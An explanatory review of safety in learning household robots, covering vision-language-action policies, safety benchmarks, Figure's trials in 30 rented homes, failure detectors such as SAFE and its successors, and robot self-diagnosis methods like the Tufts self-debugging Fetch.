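# Safety of robots that learn in human environments: self-diagnosis, self-repair and autonomous data collection

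## How learning robots work, and how they fail among people

Robots have worked in factories for decades, most of them inside fenced cells, repeating movements that an engineer wrote out in advance. A learning robot instead runs a program that engineers have trained on examples of a task, and the program works out the movements from what the robot's sensors pick up. This has let robots attempt work in places nobody arranged for them, such as kitchens, bedrooms and offices, where people and animals move about and furniture gets moved. Such robots make mistakes, often with no engineer within reach, and one promising way to improve them is to let them keep learning where they work. To do that safely, a robot would have to notice its own failures, find their causes and fix them. It would also have to gather experience with nobody watching, and could break things or learn the wrong lesson while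 doing so.

### How a robot comes by its movements

The program that turns what a robot senses into movements is its policy, now usually a large neural network. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of each possible stretch of movement A given an observation o at time t. The observation consists of the current camera images, an instruction in ordinary words ("put the cup on the shelf") and the state of the robot's joints. The output is a chunk, a short run of future motor commands. Chunks help partly because a large network may make only a few decisions a second, while the motors need tens of commands a second. Many robots therefore carry out one chunk while the model computes the next, which means they are always acting on slightly old information. In NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1, the part that interprets images runs 10 times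 a second and the part that issues movements runs 120 times a second.

Many of the strongest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by taking a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further to output movements. Such a network has already learned from the web what a cup looks like and what people mean by "shelf". Most VLAs use only current observations, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and a policy trained on them can come to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. So a robot may fumble the same cup three times in a row while its policy has no record of the first two attempts.

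Training usually begins with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task from a distance while a computer records the images and the movements. The training procedure then adjusts the network until it produces roughly the same movements when given those images. This takes a lot of human labour. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its π0 model. The robot maker Figure, announcing its first VLA in *Helix*, said that a single new behaviour required thousands of demonstrations or hours of programming by experts.

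Robots that learn by imitation tend to compound their errors. A small error moves the arm somewhere the demonstrator never took it, and because the policy has no example to follow there, another error becomes more likely. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models (VLAs) with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene.

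A later stage of training can draw on the robot's own attempts. A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish, with everything recorded during it. In a method called RECAP, developers combine demonstrations with rollouts, some performed by the robot alone and others in which an expert stepped in to correct it. They train a value function to estimate how well the task is going at each moment, and use it to score each action by how much better or worse than expected it turned out. The policy then learns from the actions together with their scores, so it can also learn from bad attempts, which are labelled as bad. Developers applied RECAP to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of these, it more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from training runs between periods of work, with experts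 on hand to correct the robot.

### One dropped cup

Suppose a household robot is putting away cups, and one slips from its gripper and breaks on the floor. The fault is the underlying defect, such as a rubber pad on the gripper that months of use have worn smooth. The failure is the visible result, in this case that the cup did not reach the shelf. The harm, if any, is the injury to someone who walks in without shoes and cuts a foot on the pieces.

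A robot can have a fault without failing, fail without hurting anyone, or hurt someone while completing its task. A worn pad causes no failure while the cups are light and dry, and it may never show up in a demonstration. *Humanoid robots are coming*, in Hindustan Times, observes that making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. A dropped cup may land on a carpet and hurt nobody. The robot may also knock over a toddler before putting the cup on the shelf, and a test that checks only the shelf will record a success.

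*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each rollout on whether the robot completed the task and whether it crossed a safety limit, for instance by pressing too hard or coming too close to a hot surface. It tests four policies in 66 simulated tabletop scenarios. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, performed best, and ACT, a forerunner of VLAs that learns from demonstrations but is not built on a web-trained network, performed worst.

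| Outcome | With the cup | OpenVLA-OFT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Cup on the shelf, nobody touched | 42% | 20% |
| Unsafe success | Cup on the shelf, toddler knocked over | 6% | 12% |
| Safe failure | Robot cannot grip the cup and leaves it | 37% | 31% |
| Unsafe failure | Cup breaks at someone's feet | 15% | 37% |

In these simulations, the less skilled model, ACT, also failed less safely. 54% of its failures crossed a safety limit, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's.

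On two simulated benchmarks, task success and safety do not rise together closely enough for a buyer to judge a robot's safety from its success rate. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks still broke a safety rule in 18–28% of episodes. In its simulated kitchens, robots broke at least one rule in 38–56% of successful episodes. In *SafeStage* (2026), the figure was 71%. The results probably differ in large part because the benchmarks forbid different things, since *SafeStage* also counts hazards the robot leaves behind, such as an object standing where it may fall. Breaking a rule in a simulator does not mean a robot would injure someone.

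### What the robot would have to do about it

A robot that dealt properly with the broken cup would have to detect that the cup had slipped and then diagnose the cause. It could compensate by moving differently while the fault remains, perhaps supporting cups from underneath. Or it could repair the fault by fitting a new pad or retraining the policy. It would then check the result and learn from the episode.

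Homes offer very few of the conditions that make faults manageable in software and in fenced factory cells. Programmers routinely read the log from a crash, rerun the program from the same starting state, and remove a bad patch the next morning. Faults are harder to manage in a factory cell, but parts arrive in known positions, so anything out of place is a sign of trouble, and an emergency stop is rarely dangerous because nobody is inside the fence.

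Sensors limit which failures a robot can detect. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show a cup's shape while leaving its weight and slipperiness uncertain, that a reaching arm can block the camera's view of the cup, and that a closed gripper does not prove a secure hold. Some failures produce hardly any signal, as when a robot goes through every motion of washing a cup but leaves it dirty. Failure detectors, programs that watch a rollout and raise an alarm when it is likely to fail, have to rely on this incomplete evidence, and their alarms are of little use unless they come before the failure.

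Finding the cause of a failure is even harder, because different faults can cause the same failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes on nothing. The robot's estimate of the object's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for the object's shape, or the arm may have moved too late. A programmer would distinguish between these explanations by running the case again with one thing changed. A robot can also experiment, for example by giving an object a small push to learn how it responds to force. But each experiment takes place in a room with people, some experiments break the object, and somebody has to put the scene back afterwards, which roboticists call a reset.

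Meanwhile the robot has to do something, and stopping, which is the safe choice for a robot behind a fence, is not always safe around people. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that abandons a request while carrying a full container. It still has to put the container down somewhere stable, because cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. The paper also describes a robot that moves a desk lamp along a path well clear of a glass pitcher, but the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle and pulls it off the table. Compensation seems especially prone to such surprises, because the robot moves in a new way that nobody has tried in that room.

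A robot needs fresh evidence from the object itself to check its condition. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot interrupted while rinsing paint out of a dark cloth and later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The task record may list the cloth as clean while paint remains in the folds. Repairs need checking too. Someone has to test a new gripper pad or a retrained policy, which means more rollouts and more resets. Errors in checking also spoil the learning. If the program that grades the attempts checks only the shelf, the rollout in which the robot knocked over the toddler goes into the training data as a good example.

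### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Robots' reliability depends heavily on where they work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) use interviews with roboticists to estimate reliability at over 99% for picking and moving goods in warehouses. One of their examples, Amazon's Vulcan arm, works in a zone without people and calls for a human when it cannot handle an item. In BMW's ten-month pilot at its South Carolina plant in 2025, a Figure humanoid robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. BMW also adapted the workspace, adding safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News. For laundry, Rivière and Denain estimate that Physical Intelligence's robots are 95% reliable on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

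In September 2026, Figure reported a broader test of household work. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there, using the Helix 2.5 policy without any new training. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Figure had trained the robot on all three elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

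Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists the rules Figure set before testing the robot. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had to fold each towel in at most three minutes, with the four corners within an inch of meeting. When it made the bed, the pillows and both duvet corners had to reach the top third, and the fabric had to be smooth. There was no partial credit, and a run failed if a person intervened for safety.

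Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its attempts. Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the count as 237 out of 420. Figure also tested a policy with the same design and task data but without Helix 2.5's pretraining on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. That policy completed 9% (8.3% according to Levi). Since the pretraining was the only difference, the comparison is good evidence that training on videos of people helps a robot cope with an unfamiliar home.

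A 56% success rate can reflect a low error rate on each step, because small errors add up over a long job. If a robot handled each toy correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time. The household would still have an untidy room after nearly half the attempts. The 44% of attempts that failed cannot serve as a rate of harm either, because the scoring counts a slightly misfolded towel the same as a run that a person had to stop for safety.

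### Why the same mistake comes back

Helix 2.5 can already respond to its own mistakes. When a fold went wrong, the robot stepped back, changed its stance or walked round the whole bed to correct it, as Infobae describes. But these corrections apply only within a single rollout and don't change the policy. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each task in all 30 homes, with good reason, since changing it between homes would have made the results harder to compare. If the robot couldn't handle a kind of duvet in the third home, it would probably have failed with the same kind in the thirtieth.

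Figure's robot is not unusual in this. According to *VLRLA* (2026), conventional pretrained VLAs have no mechanism for adapting gradually through experience gained in use. *VLRLA* proposes adding a module that uses past observations, actions and rewards to adjust what the robot does next, without changing the policy's trained parameters.

A manufacturer can collect failures from its customers, retrain the policy and send out a new version. This works well for a weakness that thousands of robots share, but much less well for a problem with one robot, such as a bumped camera or a worn gripper pad. Nor can a company send an engineer to every home with a duvet that its robot struggles to handle. These limits explain the interest in robots that learn on the job and in autonomous data collection, where a robot chooses, attempts and records tasks for later training without a person directing each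 attempt.

This kind of practice is difficult because it takes place in somebody's kitchen, and because a policy that keeps changing soon differs from the one its maker tested. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues separate running a policy from training it. Recorded experience may produce a new candidate version, but that version needs validation before it is released to any robot.

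## Detecting failure from inside the policy: SAFE

A robot must detect a failure before it can repair it or learn from it. Engineers have mostly built failure detectors one task at a time, using recordings of a robot succeeding and failing at that task. This works for a robot with a single job, but a household robot may get a new instruction every day, and nobody will record failures at each new task in advance.

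One alternative is to have a VLM watch the camera feed and judge whether the task is going well. This works for any task, but it is slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed one such monitor at 2.3 seconds per judgement, and a cup falls from a kitchen counter to the floor in less than half a second.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, looked for signs of failure inside the policy instead. A VLA computes thousands of intermediate numbers to work out its next movement. If those numbers differ between rollouts that are going well and rollouts that are going badly, a very small program could use them to detect failure while the robot works. Gu and colleagues wanted one detector for all tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained on, because VLAs fail most on unfamiliar tasks, where success rates drop from 80–90% to 30–60%.

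### From hidden features to a failure score

A VLA passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. SAFE uses the final layer's list, called the hidden features, which the network then converts into movements. At each time t, SAFE condenses these features into a single vector eₜ.

To check that the features held a useful signal, Gu and colleagues ran π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on ten simulated tasks and plotted its features in two dimensions. Features from failing rollouts gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one rollout, the features stayed outside this "failure zone" while the robot carried a pot normally, then moved into it when the robot dropped the pot.

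Failures by OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, instead formed scattered clumps, and on a real robot arm the map showed no clear separation. In the simulator, π0-FAST mostly failed in one way, with the arm moving unstably and drifting out of the camera's view. Its neat zone may therefore reflect that one way of failing more than failure in general.

The detector is a neural network with only one or two layers, and it comes in two versions. The MLP version (for multilayer perceptron, a very simple kind of network) treats each moment separately. It turns the features into a number between 0 and 1 and adds that number to a running total:

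sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is the network, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and sₜ is the failure score at time t. The LSTM version uses a network that carries memory from one time step to the next, and its score always stays between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each policy decision.

Training needs only one label per rollout, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. For the MLP version, training minimizes sₜ throughout successful rollouts and t − sₜ throughout failed ones, since t is the highest total possible after t steps. The drawback of a single label is that if a robot carries a cup well for twenty seconds and then drops it, the rollout counts as a failure from the first second.

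### Where to set the alarm

The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In the MLP version, the score is a running total that only grows, so a long successful rollout would eventually cross a fixed threshold and trigger a false alarm. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes over the course of a rollout. Gu and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a general method for turning a score into a decision with a known error rate.

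Suppose engineers have 99 recorded rollouts in which the robot succeeded, and they are willing to accept a false alarm in 10% of successful rollouts. A simple version of the method has four steps:

1. Using a separate batch of successful rollouts, work out the average score at each time t. Call it μₜ.
2. For each of the 99 rollouts, find the largest amount by which its score ever rose above μₜ.
3. Sort these 99 amounts and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
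4. From then on, raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds μₜ + q.

The threshold q is the 90th smallest amount because, if a hundredth successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its largest rise is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all hundred. That rise therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. In general, with n calibration rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate α, q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest amount, where the brackets mean rounding up.

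SAFE replaces the constant q with a margin hₜ that varies with time, and is wider at moments when successful rollouts ordinarily differ more from one another. The threshold is then

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

and the alarm sounds when sₜ > δₜ. If successful rollouts have an average score of 4 at some moment and the margin there is 2, a score of 6.5 sets off the alarm.

This threshold guarantees only that, if a rollout is going to succeed and comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts, the probability of an alarm at any point during it is at most α. The second condition is called exchangeability, and it means that someone given all hundred rollouts in shuffled order could not tell which was the new one. The false-alarm rate is an average over all tasks, so a detector that gave false alarms in 2% of towel-folding rollouts and 18% of cup-carrying rollouts would still meet a 10% limit if the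 two were equally common.

The calibration uses no failed rollouts, so the procedure does not limit how many failures the detector misses. Even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy the guarantee. Only experiments can show how many failures SAFE catches.

### How well SAFE tells failures from successes

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in two simulators and on a real arm. In LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks, they ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and kept three tasks out of the detector's training. In SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots, they ran a reproduction of π0 on four tasks per robot and held out one. On the real robot, a Franka arm running π0-FAST, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a knife on a plate and unfolding a cloth. They held out three of these tasks.

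The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect detector 100%. ROC-AUC uses no threshold, so it evaluates the score but not the alarm.

In LIBERO, a failed rollout runs until time is up, while a successful one stops early, so a detector that only counted the seconds would score 100 on this measure. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest.

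On held-out tasks, SAFE's MLP version averaged 78.0 across the four simulated tests, compared with 73.9 for the best older method. That method also uses the VLA's hidden features, storing those from past rollouts and checking whether the current ones are closer to the successes or to the failures. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to be in the features themselves, with SAFE's small network adding about four points. Most of that gain comes from SimplerEnv, where each robot had only one held-out task. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, the older method scored higher, at 84.6 to SAFE's 80.4.

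On the real arm, the MLP version scored 86.8 on tasks it had trained on and 64.2 on held-out tasks. The best older method reached 60.3 on the held-out tasks. A score of 64.2 is weak for a robot that meets new tasks every week, because it means that in more than a third of pairs of one successful and one failed rollout, the detector rated the successful one as more likely to fail. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

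The false-alarm guarantee also weakened on new tasks, because it requires calibration and use to match, and a held-out task breaks that condition. In three of the five tests, SAFE's false-alarm rate was higher than the one its designers had set. The older methods had the same problem.

An alarm should also come early enough to be useful. In LIBERO simulations, with α at 15%, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step. Alarms that early could only be based on the opening scene, the instruction or the first planned movement, so SAFE was probably detecting difficult starting conditions. In two real-robot examples the alarm came later, once after the policy had frozen and once after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

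*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) later measured how early SAFE detects failures, using 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, a successor to π0, with the false-alarm rate at 5%. The LSTM version had caught 37% of the failures halfway through the time allowed and 72% by the end. The MLP version had caught only 8% by halfway, but 77% by the end.

### False alarms in a thousand household tasks

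Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 household tasks and succeeds at 90% of them. Its detector gives a false alarm in 5% of successful rollouts and catches 75% of failures. These detection rates are close to what Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for SAFE in simulation. The detector would then raise 45 false alarms during the 900 successes, catch 75 of the 100 failures and miss 25. Of its 120 alarms, about 38% would be false.

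The same detector gives very different results on robots with different success rates. The first row of the table uses the 56% success rate that Figure reported for Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes.

| Robot's success rate | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 28 | 330 | 110 | 8% |
| 90% | 45 | 75 | 25 | 38% |
| 98% | 49 | 15 | 5 | 77% |

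As the robot improves, there are fewer failures to catch, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. For the best robot, in the last row of the table, only 23% of alarms are real, and its owner would probably start ignoring them. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm declares a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which would be 95% in this example, but it is easy to misread this as the share of alarms that are real.

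A lower α means fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Gu and colleagues point out that where safety is at stake, a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm. This applies much more to a robot carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil than to one folding towels. It would make sense to set α according to what the robot is holding, and to raise it when a mistake could injure someone, despite the extra false alarms.

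### When the kitchen changes

The example assumed that the detector performs as well in the home as it did in testing. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies how clutter, new objects, different lighting or a differently worded request can make it perform worse. The method keeps SAFE's design but changes the data. Engineers take familiar tasks, place irrelevant objects in the scene or rephrase the instruction, and run the policy again. They then add the resulting rollouts to the detector's training and calibration data.

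SAFE reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. It is high only when both are high. The paper averages F1 over nine settings of α, from 10% to 90%, and compares each detector with a rule that always predicts failure.

| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
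| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests, but with π0 on the real arm both had lower F1 scores than a rule that predicts failure every time. Such a rule is useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score when failures are common. Its score of 0.73 here implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. Even so, neither detector reached 0.73 at any setting of α. At the 10% setting, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which is possible only if it missed most of the failures.

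Part of the trouble may be that SAFE's calibration for that test used only 14 successful rollouts. Under the simple rule above, a 10% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at the largest rise of the 14 (⌈15 × 0.9⌉ = 14), so one unusual success could set it too high for failures to reach.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but their values are not comparable with *SAFE*'s. They compute theirs from the alarms at each setting of α, in a way that gives 0 to a detector that always predicts failure. *SAFE*'s method gives 50 to a detector that scores every rollout the same.

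Adding more variety to the data did not reliably help. The detector generally did worse when the data included changes of lighting, tabletop colour and grammar than with extra objects and simple rephrasings alone. SAFECAST also does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Retraining a policy alters its hidden features, so a software update can invalidate the calibration even if the kitchen stays the same.

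### Other signals, with and without failures

SAFE and SAFECAST both need failed rollouts for training, and in a home each failure may break something. One alternative is to collect the failures in a simulator. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector for π0 entirely on simulated rollouts and used real ones only for calibration. It reached an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real rollouts.

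Hide-and-Seek, the detector that Park and colleagues built, also needs failed rollouts for training. It takes features tied to the VLA's actions as input. Although each label covers a whole rollout, the training avoids treating the twenty good seconds before a dropped cup as failure. It compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one, and penalises the network unless the failed rollout's score is higher by a set margin. It then finds the sharpest jump in the failed rollout's score, takes that as the moment when things went wrong, and pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it.

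This seems to help on new tasks. On a real arm running π0.5, Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Hide-and-Seek reached 91% on held-out cube tasks and 97% on held-out kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE's MLP version. SAFE did slightly better on the cube tasks both had trained on, 99% to 97%, which fits the idea that labelling every moment as failure teaches a detector too much about particular tasks.

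Other detectors do without failures altogether. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signals. One is how far the VLA's final-layer features f have moved from those it produced on its training data:

d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ measures how much they vary, separately and together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary. The other signal is disagreement between successive plans. If a VLA plans again before finishing a chunk, the unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the two plans repeatedly conflict over those moments, for example because one moves the hand left and the other moves it right, the robot is probably failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold.

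Disagreement between plans works well as a signal when the robot starts to move jerkily, but distance from the training data works better when it repeats the same useless movement, because those plans may agree perfectly. Across six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark, combining the two signals ranked in the top three of six methods in almost every case, though two of the other five methods were the two signals used alone.

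VLA-FAIL also keeps its thresholds constant over time, because a threshold that changes as the task runs, like SAFE's, does not suit tasks whose length varies a lot. Many household tasks vary this way. Tidying a living room, for example, takes longer when there are more toys on the floor.

VLA-FAIL is most likely to miss confident failures, in which the robot smoothly does the wrong thing in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues' example is a policy that ignores its instruction. Such mistakes are not rare. When Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, its success rate fell from above 90% on the original task to between 50% and 60%. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that robots working around people cannot rely on VLA-FAIL alone.

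Progress Probes, from Bhardwaj and colleagues, check whether the robot is behind schedule. The probe is a weighted sum of the VLA's internal numbers, fitted to successful demonstrations to estimate what fraction of the task remains. If successful runs last 60 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. A large enough lag sets off the alarm.

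Bhardwaj and colleagues used a real arm running π0.5 to test, on held-out tasks, how well each detector separated the moments before a failure from those after it. Progress Probes scored 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance, and SAFE's MLP version scored 0.60, even though SAFE had failures to learn from. The evidence is thin, with only 20 rollouts per task. On pouring coffee beans, Progress Probes scored 0.26 when their training included the task and 0.84 when it did not, which is hard to explain except as noise. Falling behind schedule is also a questionable sign of failure in a home, because a robot that correctly waits for a toddler to get out of the way falls behind too and could set off an alarm.

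### After the alarm

Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help when SAFE raises an alarm. Stopping is the simplest option, though it isn't always safe when the robot is holding something.

Backing up suits mistakes that the robot can undo. In some of SAFE's simulated failures, the gripper closed on nothing and the arm went through the motions of placing an object it was not holding. Returning to the object and trying again would take a few seconds. Backing up would not help with spilled coffee, and a policy with no record of its last attempt may well repeat the mistake.

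Asking for help brings in the judgement of the resident or of an operator who can take over by teleoperation, but it also uses up people's patience. At 20 tasks a day, the robot with the 90% success rate would raise two or three alarms, roughly one of them false.

It is still unclear how much damage these alarms would prevent. Nobody intervened during *SAFE*'s rollouts, so the tests measure only how well alarms match outcomes. Seligmann and colleagues likewise leave handing control to a person for future work. Whether the robot should stop, back up or ask for help also depends on what has gone wrong. A failure score is a single number that can be equally high for a worn gripper pad and a badly lit shelf, so the robot also needs some way of finding the cause.

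## Finding the cause of a failure: the Tufts self-debugging robot

A household robot that keeps dropping cups may need a new gripper pad, a recalibrated camera or a retrained policy. Each fix addresses a different cause and does not help with the others.

Engineers diagnosed robots long before VLAs existed, mostly by comparing sensor readings with their expected values. The difference is called a residual. A wheel's residual is close to zero when the wheel turns at the commanded speed and large when it jams. An expert draws up a table with a row for each fault and a column for each residual, and marks which residuals each fault should move away from zero. Each row is called the fault's signature. When the robot fails, a program looks for the signature that best matches the latest residuals.

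*Fault Diagnosis in Robot Task Execution* (Banerjee and Chernova, 2019) used such a table for a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had to carry a cube from a table, through a doorway, to a shelf. Some of the 96 residuals came from checks on components, such as whether camera data was still arriving. Others recorded what the software treated as true, such as that the door was open, and which step of the task was under way. The step matters because a closed door is a fault only when the robot needs to go through it. The program also searched backwards in time, because if the gripper misses the cube in step 5, the robot may not detect this until step 11, when it looks for the cube on the shelf.

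In 26 simulated runs, 20 of which failed, the method correctly identified every fault in a component or in a specific step of the task. It could not diagnose faults in the detectors, and it relied on a table that Banerjee and Chernova had built from long experience with this robot.

Their robot also had a fault that it could not identify from any table. When it lost track of its position, it produced the same residuals as when it bumped into something. Collecting more of the same measurements cannot distinguish two such faults, so the robot has to do something whose result depends on which fault it has. For example, it might look for a landmark at a known position, which a lost robot would see in the wrong place.

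### Testing the camera with the gripper

In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2024) of Tufts University programmed a Fetch robot to run this kind of test on itself. The program uses a graph of 34 points joined by arrows. Eight are checks, such as "camera can see gripper". Sixteen are parts and processes, such as the arm or obstacle detection, and ten are possible problems, such as an obstructed camera. The arrows show which evidence bears on which part and which problem a broken part suggests. If the camera fails to see the gripper, the program treats both the camera and the arm as possibly faulty.

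The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. While it works, it runs every check that applies at that moment. Some need no extra movement, such as comparing the motion measured at the wheels with the motion measured by an inertial sensor.
2. If a check fails, it interrupts the task and follows the arrows to list every problem that could be responsible.
3. It lists the checks that could narrow the suspects down, leaving out any it has already run and any that bear on every suspect equally.
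4. It picks a check that bears on about half the suspects, so that either result clears about half of them.
5. Its planning software works out the movements needed for that check, and the robot carries them out.
6. When no useful check remains, it picks a suspect, plans a way to remove the problem and returns to the task. If the task fails again, it tries the next suspect.

With perfect halving, four checks would be enough for all ten problems, since four yes-or-no results have 16 combinations.

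Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrated the method in four scenarios, each time while the robot was driving to a destination. In the first, an object covered the depth camera on the robot's head, so the robot detected obstacles everywhere and could not find a path. According to its wheels and inertial sensors, it was moving as commanded, but it was getting no closer to its goal. The robot held its gripper up to the camera and failed to see it, so the fault could be in the camera or the arm. It then held the gripper in front of its LIDAR, a laser distance sensor in the base. The LIDAR detected the gripper, so the arm was working. A broken camera and an obstructed one have the same signature in this graph. The robot had no remedy for a broken camera, so it swept its arm across its face, cleared the obstruction and drove on.

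In the second scenario, the researchers covered the LIDAR to imitate damage. The robot could see its gripper with the camera, so it identified the LIDAR as the likely fault and swept its arm in front of the sensor. When that did not help, it diagnosed the LIDAR as broken, ignored its data and finished the trip at a much lower speed.

The third scenario imitated a bad collision. Tape covered the head camera, and altered motor commands made the left wheel turn too slowly. After a failed sweep, the robot ignored the camera and detected that it was still drifting to one side. It steered against the drift and reached its destination. In the last scenario, someone triggered the emergency stop, which cut power to all the motors. Every test that involved movement failed, so the robot could not isolate the cause. It ranked a power failure as most likely and called for a human.

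Both sensors that the robot diagnosed as broken in these demonstrations were working but covered, and a person could have uncovered either in seconds. The robot ruled out an obstruction because its sweep had failed, but a failed sweep shows only that the arm could not remove whatever was there. In a home, the same mistake would leave the robot driving around people without one of its main obstacle sensors.

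A diagnostic movement can endanger people nearby. The robot swings its arm in front of its head and base when it suspects a fault in its camera or LIDAR, so it may not detect a toddler within reach. Thierauf and Scheutz select tests based on how well each one distinguishes between possible causes of the failure, but do not account for the risk of the movement.

People also had to give the robot a good deal of help in advance, by supplying the list of problems and their remedies and drawing most of the graph by hand. In *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models*, Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer (2021) show how much diagnosis depends on such lists. Their robot failed to grasp a drawer handle in 84 of 100 attempts. They labelled 163 causes, 69 of which were reaching from too far away. An earlier version of their model could not express "too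 far in front", so it could not have diagnosed those 69.

### Why does the robot keep dropping cups?

The Tufts robot treats all faults as equally likely and each check as conclusive. A robot can do better by keeping a probability for each cause and updating it after each test. Suppose that, from the maker's repair records, a robot that keeps dropping cups has a worn pad 30% of the time, a shifted camera 20% of the time and a poor policy 50% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

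The robot can run two tests. In the camera check, it moves its empty gripper to several positions and compares the gripper's position according to the camera with its position according to the joint sensors. In the lift test, it bypasses the policy and grasps a plastic cup with a fixed grip that an engineer programmed, then lifts the cup two centimetres above a folded towel.

| | Worn pad | Shifted camera | Poor policy |
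|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of passing the camera check | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Probability after a pass | 36% | 3% | 61% |
| Chance of a slip in the lift test | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after a slip | 82% | 1% | 17% |

Each update uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of the observed result under that cause, then divides by the total of these products. After the camera check, the three products are 0.27, 0.02 and 0.45, which add up to 0.74, so the probability of a worn pad is 0.27 / 0.74, or 36%. The check nearly rules out the camera, but the odds of pad to policy remain 3 to 5 because both causes make the observed result equally likely, and only the lift test can distinguish them.

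The robot must also choose which test to run first. A test's expected information gain is how much it should reduce uncertainty on average, measured in bits. Before any testing, it is 0.36 bits for the camera check and 0.35 for the lift test. Since the two are about equally informative, the robot should start with the camera check, which carries no risk of dropping anything. The benchmark in *RoboDX* (Dan, 2026) includes a reference program that chooses each test by its expected information gain per unit of cost. A household robot could use the same rule with the risk of injury included in the cost.

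The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three causes is present. If the pad is worn and the policy is also poor, or if the cups are wet, the robot will still divide 100% of the probability among three explanations that are all wrong.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can describe faults in ordinary words, so nobody has to list them in a graph. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained one to explain robot failures. Recordings of failures with known causes are scarce, so they generated their own in a simulator. Their program, FailGen, altered successful demonstrations of 79 tasks to make them fail in seven ways, such as loosening the grip partway, turning the hand to the wrong angle or sending it to the wrong object. This gave them about 49,000 images paired with questions and correct answers.

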